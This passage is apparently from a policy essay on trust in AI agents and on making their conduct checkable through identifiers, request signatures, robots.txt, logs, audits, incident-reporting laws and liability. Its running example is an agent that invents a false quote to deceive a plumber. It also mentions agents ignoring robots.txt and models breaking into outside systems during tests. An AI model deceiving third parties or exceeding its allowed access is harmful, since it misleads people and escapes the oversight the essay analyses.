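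People are somewhat sensitive to the quality of an AI's answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. But in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the AI's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed.

A chatbot's manner also affects how people respond to it. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated a chatbot with an "objective" style about half a point lower on trust, out of five, than the ordinary version. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a small study, a warm style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers, and only seven participants mentioned the warmth. A courteous agent that emails a plumber on someone's behalf might sway the plumber in the same way, but these participants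 were using a chatbot themselves, not receiving its emails. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most trust research covers systems that give advice, not systems that act.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to running Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, which always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people went along with the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they went along with the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

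Their trust was warranted only when someone told them how well the adviser had done. The plumber will get such feedback on Thursday, when she finds out whether anyone is at home, but she will never get any about the £160 quote.

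## Ways to make an agent's conduct checkable

A California police officer who sees a robotaxi run a red light can identify the car, knows which law it broke, and can issue a notice that the operator must pass on to the agency that controls its permit. Enforcement on the street takes four steps: identifying the actor, knowing the rule, reporting the breach and imposing a consequence. By contrast, the plumber who lost £25 to a false quote may not know that an AI agent wrote to her.

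*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures. Identifiers would show people that they were dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would let the company running an agent stop bad behaviour as it happened, and activity logs would let investigators reconstruct it afterwards. The paper offered these measures as options to study rather than rules to adopt immediately, partly because of the risks to users' privacy.

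### Finding out who is acting

An identifier would help the plumber only if she could see it in the email and use it to find a company that could trace the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest linking identifiers to an "agent card", which could list the agent's permissions, test results and past incidents, and the companies responsible for it. If people reported a scam, a regulator could look up the card and ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

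*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) is a draft proposal for a simpler card that lists an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and cryptographic keys. Operators would write their own cards, so a careless operator could describe its agent as favourably as a careful one.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) read the public documentation for 30 prominent agents. For 21, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave this disclosure to the businesses that use the tools. Seven agents had published names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. The index covers agents available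 at the end of 2025, before Dots and Muse, and the researchers did not test how the agents behaved.

### What a signature proves

Each request to a website includes a line of text naming the software that sent it, and any program can write "ChatGPT-User" there. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how agents could sign their requests. Their draft is for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The check works like this:

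1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from a few details, including the website's name, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The website's server fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and runs a calculation that succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature from exactly those details.

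A successful check proves that someone with the private key signed those details. The website can then recognise the same operator on later visits and limit or block its agents. Meunier and Major stress that the check does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. A missing signature proves nothing, since most web requests have none.

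A signature also doesn't show that an AI is at work. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script could use an authenticated agent's identity. According to *AI Identity* (2026), people can also make unlimited, cryptographically identical copies of an agent. Like a taxi firm's livery, a signature can therefore identify the operator but not the individual agent. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person their own key, because websites could use the keys to track people. This protects users' privacy, but a shop would need the operator's help to find out whose agent had visited.

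A signature can also be poor evidence in a dispute, because it only has to cover the website's name, not the page or the contents of the request. A shop that received one signed request could attach the signature to a different order, and the check would still succeed until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Operators can prevent this reuse by also signing the page address and a digest of the contents. If someone steals a private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its list, but websites may still accept signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies of the list.

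An agent that began inventing rival quotes would still sign its requests in the same way. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, a "verified" label can support warranted trust about which operator's key an agent uses. The label may also reassure people about the agent's honesty, but it gives them no grounds for trusting it. These signatures apply to web requests, so they would not identify the agent in an email sent from the homeowner's account.

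### When honest labels are penalised

Agents that give their real names can lose access to websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested 10,000 popular websites with software that imitated a browser, changing only the name it gave. When the software called itself ChatGPT-User, 74% of sites sent the same page they sent the browser, 5% sent a different page and 21% refused it. Only 5.7% of sites refused an unknown bot, and 0.5% refused the Firefox browser.

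The researchers also had Anthropic's real page fetcher, which uses network addresses that the company publishes, request a sample of pages. It received 77% of the pages that had blocked the researchers' own software when that software used the fetcher's name, so most of those blocks seem to have been aimed at agents that could not prove their identity.

By Spence's reasoning, the incentives are backwards, because an agent that labels itself truthfully loses access it would keep with a false label. Signatures could especially help small developers, because dedicated network addresses are expensive. But a small developer would still have to persuade websites, or the companies that filter their traffic, to admit an unfamiliar agent.

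### Whether agents follow robots.txt

Unlike most bystanders, website owners can write rules for the machines they meet. They can list the pages that automated visitors may read in a file called robots.txt. But visitors can ignore the file, and *terms.txt* (2026) describes it as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) built two websites to test which AI services look at the file at all. Between September and November 2026, they asked the services questions about pages on these sites. They gave each service its own version of a page's address, so they could match requests in their server logs to the service responsible, whatever name the service gave.

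| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name given to the website | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary Mac browser |
| Typical number of requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requested robots.txt | No | Yes | No |
| Requests for a missing or forbidden page | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |

xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks. Someone reading the logs without the special addresses would have struggled to tell that one company was behind them.

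The test robots.txt files allowed every visitor to read every page, so the experiment could not establish the researchers' conclusion that OpenAI and xAI do not honour such files. It did show that two of the fetchers did not request the file. They could have followed a ban only if their companies had learned of it some other way, such as from another of their crawlers. That possibility probably matters little for OpenAI, which states that robots.txt "may not apply" when a user's question prompts the visit. Anthropic says its fetcher follows the file even then.

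Other data do include bans. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, which monitors bots and licenses content. The 15% is a share of the fetchers TollBit identified on European sites. ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files. TollBit counts every such request as a violation, whatever the operator's policy, and has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt is not enough.

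An agent can also look compliant because few sites restrict it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. Digiday, using TollBit's data, reported that 30% of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt. That figure counts requests rather than fetchers, so the fall from 30% to 15% is not evidence of improvement. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research that found crawlers were less likely to obey stricter instructions, which are presumably the ones that matter most to site owners.

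People dispute whether these visits break a rule. Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that its assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches a page for someone. This is a reasonable defence if the assistant reads the page once for one person. But Chen, Canini and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also used stored pages to answer other people's questions, which is closer to running a library. The website's owner would see one visit and could not tell how many people had received the contents.

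Some website owners no longer rely on agents' cooperation. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, began blocking agents by default on pages with adverts in September 2026, though only for websites new to its service. It can also withdraw an operator's trusted status across its network. That status is the closest thing agents have to a driving permit, and a private company controls it. Operators also can't always find out the rules. Chen, Chen and Karray found that a few intermediaries were responsible for most refusals, and that 88% of the refusals of agents' page fetchers were not listed in the site's robots.txt.

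### Logs, audits and published tests

An investigator could establish in a few minutes that the £160 quote was false by comparing the plumber's emails with the operator's log. Chan and colleagues recommend that operators keep records and that the services used by agents do the same, because each can record a different part of what happened. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically, which arguably makes the agents' actions more transparent than those of human agents.

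An auditor could look for false quotes without waiting for a complaint. Suppose an operator's agents send 50,000 messages a month that mention a rival's price. The auditor picks 300 at random and compares each with what the agent had read. If all 300 are accurate, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of false quotes is below about 1%. That could still mean nearly 500 false quotes a month, but it is far better evidence than any one recipient could collect. The messages went to real people, so the auditor would not have to wonder whether the agents had behaved differently because they suspected a test. The auditor would still need to check that the operator had handed over all its records.

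Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and could document it for only three. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had likewise found plenty of public information about what agents could do, but little about their safety, in the first edition of the index, *The AI Agent Index*. Companies may do more testing than they publish, and only four of the 30 developers gave the researchers substantive comments on their entries.

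Published results can also cover only the underlying model, not the agent built on it. Only four agents had safety documents of their own. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely only on documents about the model risk "false assurance", because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. A model that never invents a quote in a laboratory conversation might do so once a company builds it into a product that rewards it for saving money.

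Better records would reduce users' privacy. The log of the boiler repair might include the homeowner's emails, his calendar and when he is out. Chan and colleagues warn that when agents do much of people's business, information about the agents may amount to information about the people, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. They suggest giving most investigators only totals or anonymised records, and releasing identifiable ones when someone shows a compelling need.

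Some companies already promise business customers that they will not keep logs. Real-time monitoring can partly replace logs, since software can check a message before it goes out without keeping a copy. For example, a monitor could hold back a quote that did not match any page the agent had read. But it can catch only the problems it can recognise at that moment, and it leaves an auditor with less to examine.

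### Reporting a breach

California and New York have created official channels for reporting AI incidents, but they are for disasters. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. There are four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury
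- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A false quote for a boiler repair falls far below that. An agent that broke into an outside organisation's computers, as Anthropic's models did during cybersecurity tests, would probably not qualify either unless it hurt someone or did enormous damage.

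Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit anything companies call trade secrets. Cal OES must publish an annual report on the incidents, starting in January 2027. LawAI considers it unclear what consequences a report will have.

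New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also let the public report critical safety incidents. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The attorney general will be able to seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Individuals cannot sue under the act, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, so someone harmed by an agent can alert the state but cannot make it act.

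Illinois will require large developers of advanced models to have annual independent audits from 2028, but an audit of how a company manages catastrophic risks could easily miss small deceptions.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the act can complain to the responsible national authority. A plumber in Dublin might therefore be able to complain if an agent emailed her without identifying itself as an AI, though she would first have to find out that it was one. Even with the disclosure, she would not know whether any quote the agent gave her was real.

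The American incident laws exempt small developers, which spares them the paperwork. The laws also leave out many companies that build agents on someone else's model. Requiring audits of all these companies would be hard to justify, because an audit that costs a large company very little could use up a small one's budget. A state could require audits only for agents that deal with many outsiders or handle a lot of money.

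### Making operators pay for harm

Another view is that lawmakers should worry less about making agents visible and instead make companies pay for the harm their agents cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for problems itself, and it knows far more about its agents than any regulator. Developers of harmless agents would have no forms to fill in. If the law also required insurance, victims could collect from companies too small to pay, and insurers would charge more for agents that caused more losses.

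This would probably work well when the harm is obvious, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files or sends money to the wrong account. It also helps if the victim has good records and lawyers. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent, and filed a complaint in federal court in 2025.

The plumber's loss is different because she doesn't know about it. Suppose victims discover and prove one false quote in a thousand. An operator that had to repay £25 for each proven case would expect to pay 2.5 pence per false quote. For the expected payment to equal the harm, a court would have to award £25,000 per case, which no small-claims judge is likely to do. Insurance would not solve this, because harms that nobody discovers produce no claims, and an insurer would charge honest and dishonest agents the same.

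If audits of operators' logs raised the rate of discovery to one in ten, an award of £250 would be enough. Liability for hidden harms therefore depends on some of the visibility it is meant to replace, but that visibility doesn't have to be public. An insurer could require access to the logs as a condition of cover and keep its findings confidential, so fewer people would see the homeowner's emails.

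A court would also have to decide who should pay. One company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third set it up for its customers. Staufer and colleagues warn that such chains may leave no one clearly responsible. The homeowner kept the £25, but he never asked for a false quote and doesn't know that his agent sent one. If the agent had an identifier that named the companies involved, the plumber would at least know where to send her claim.
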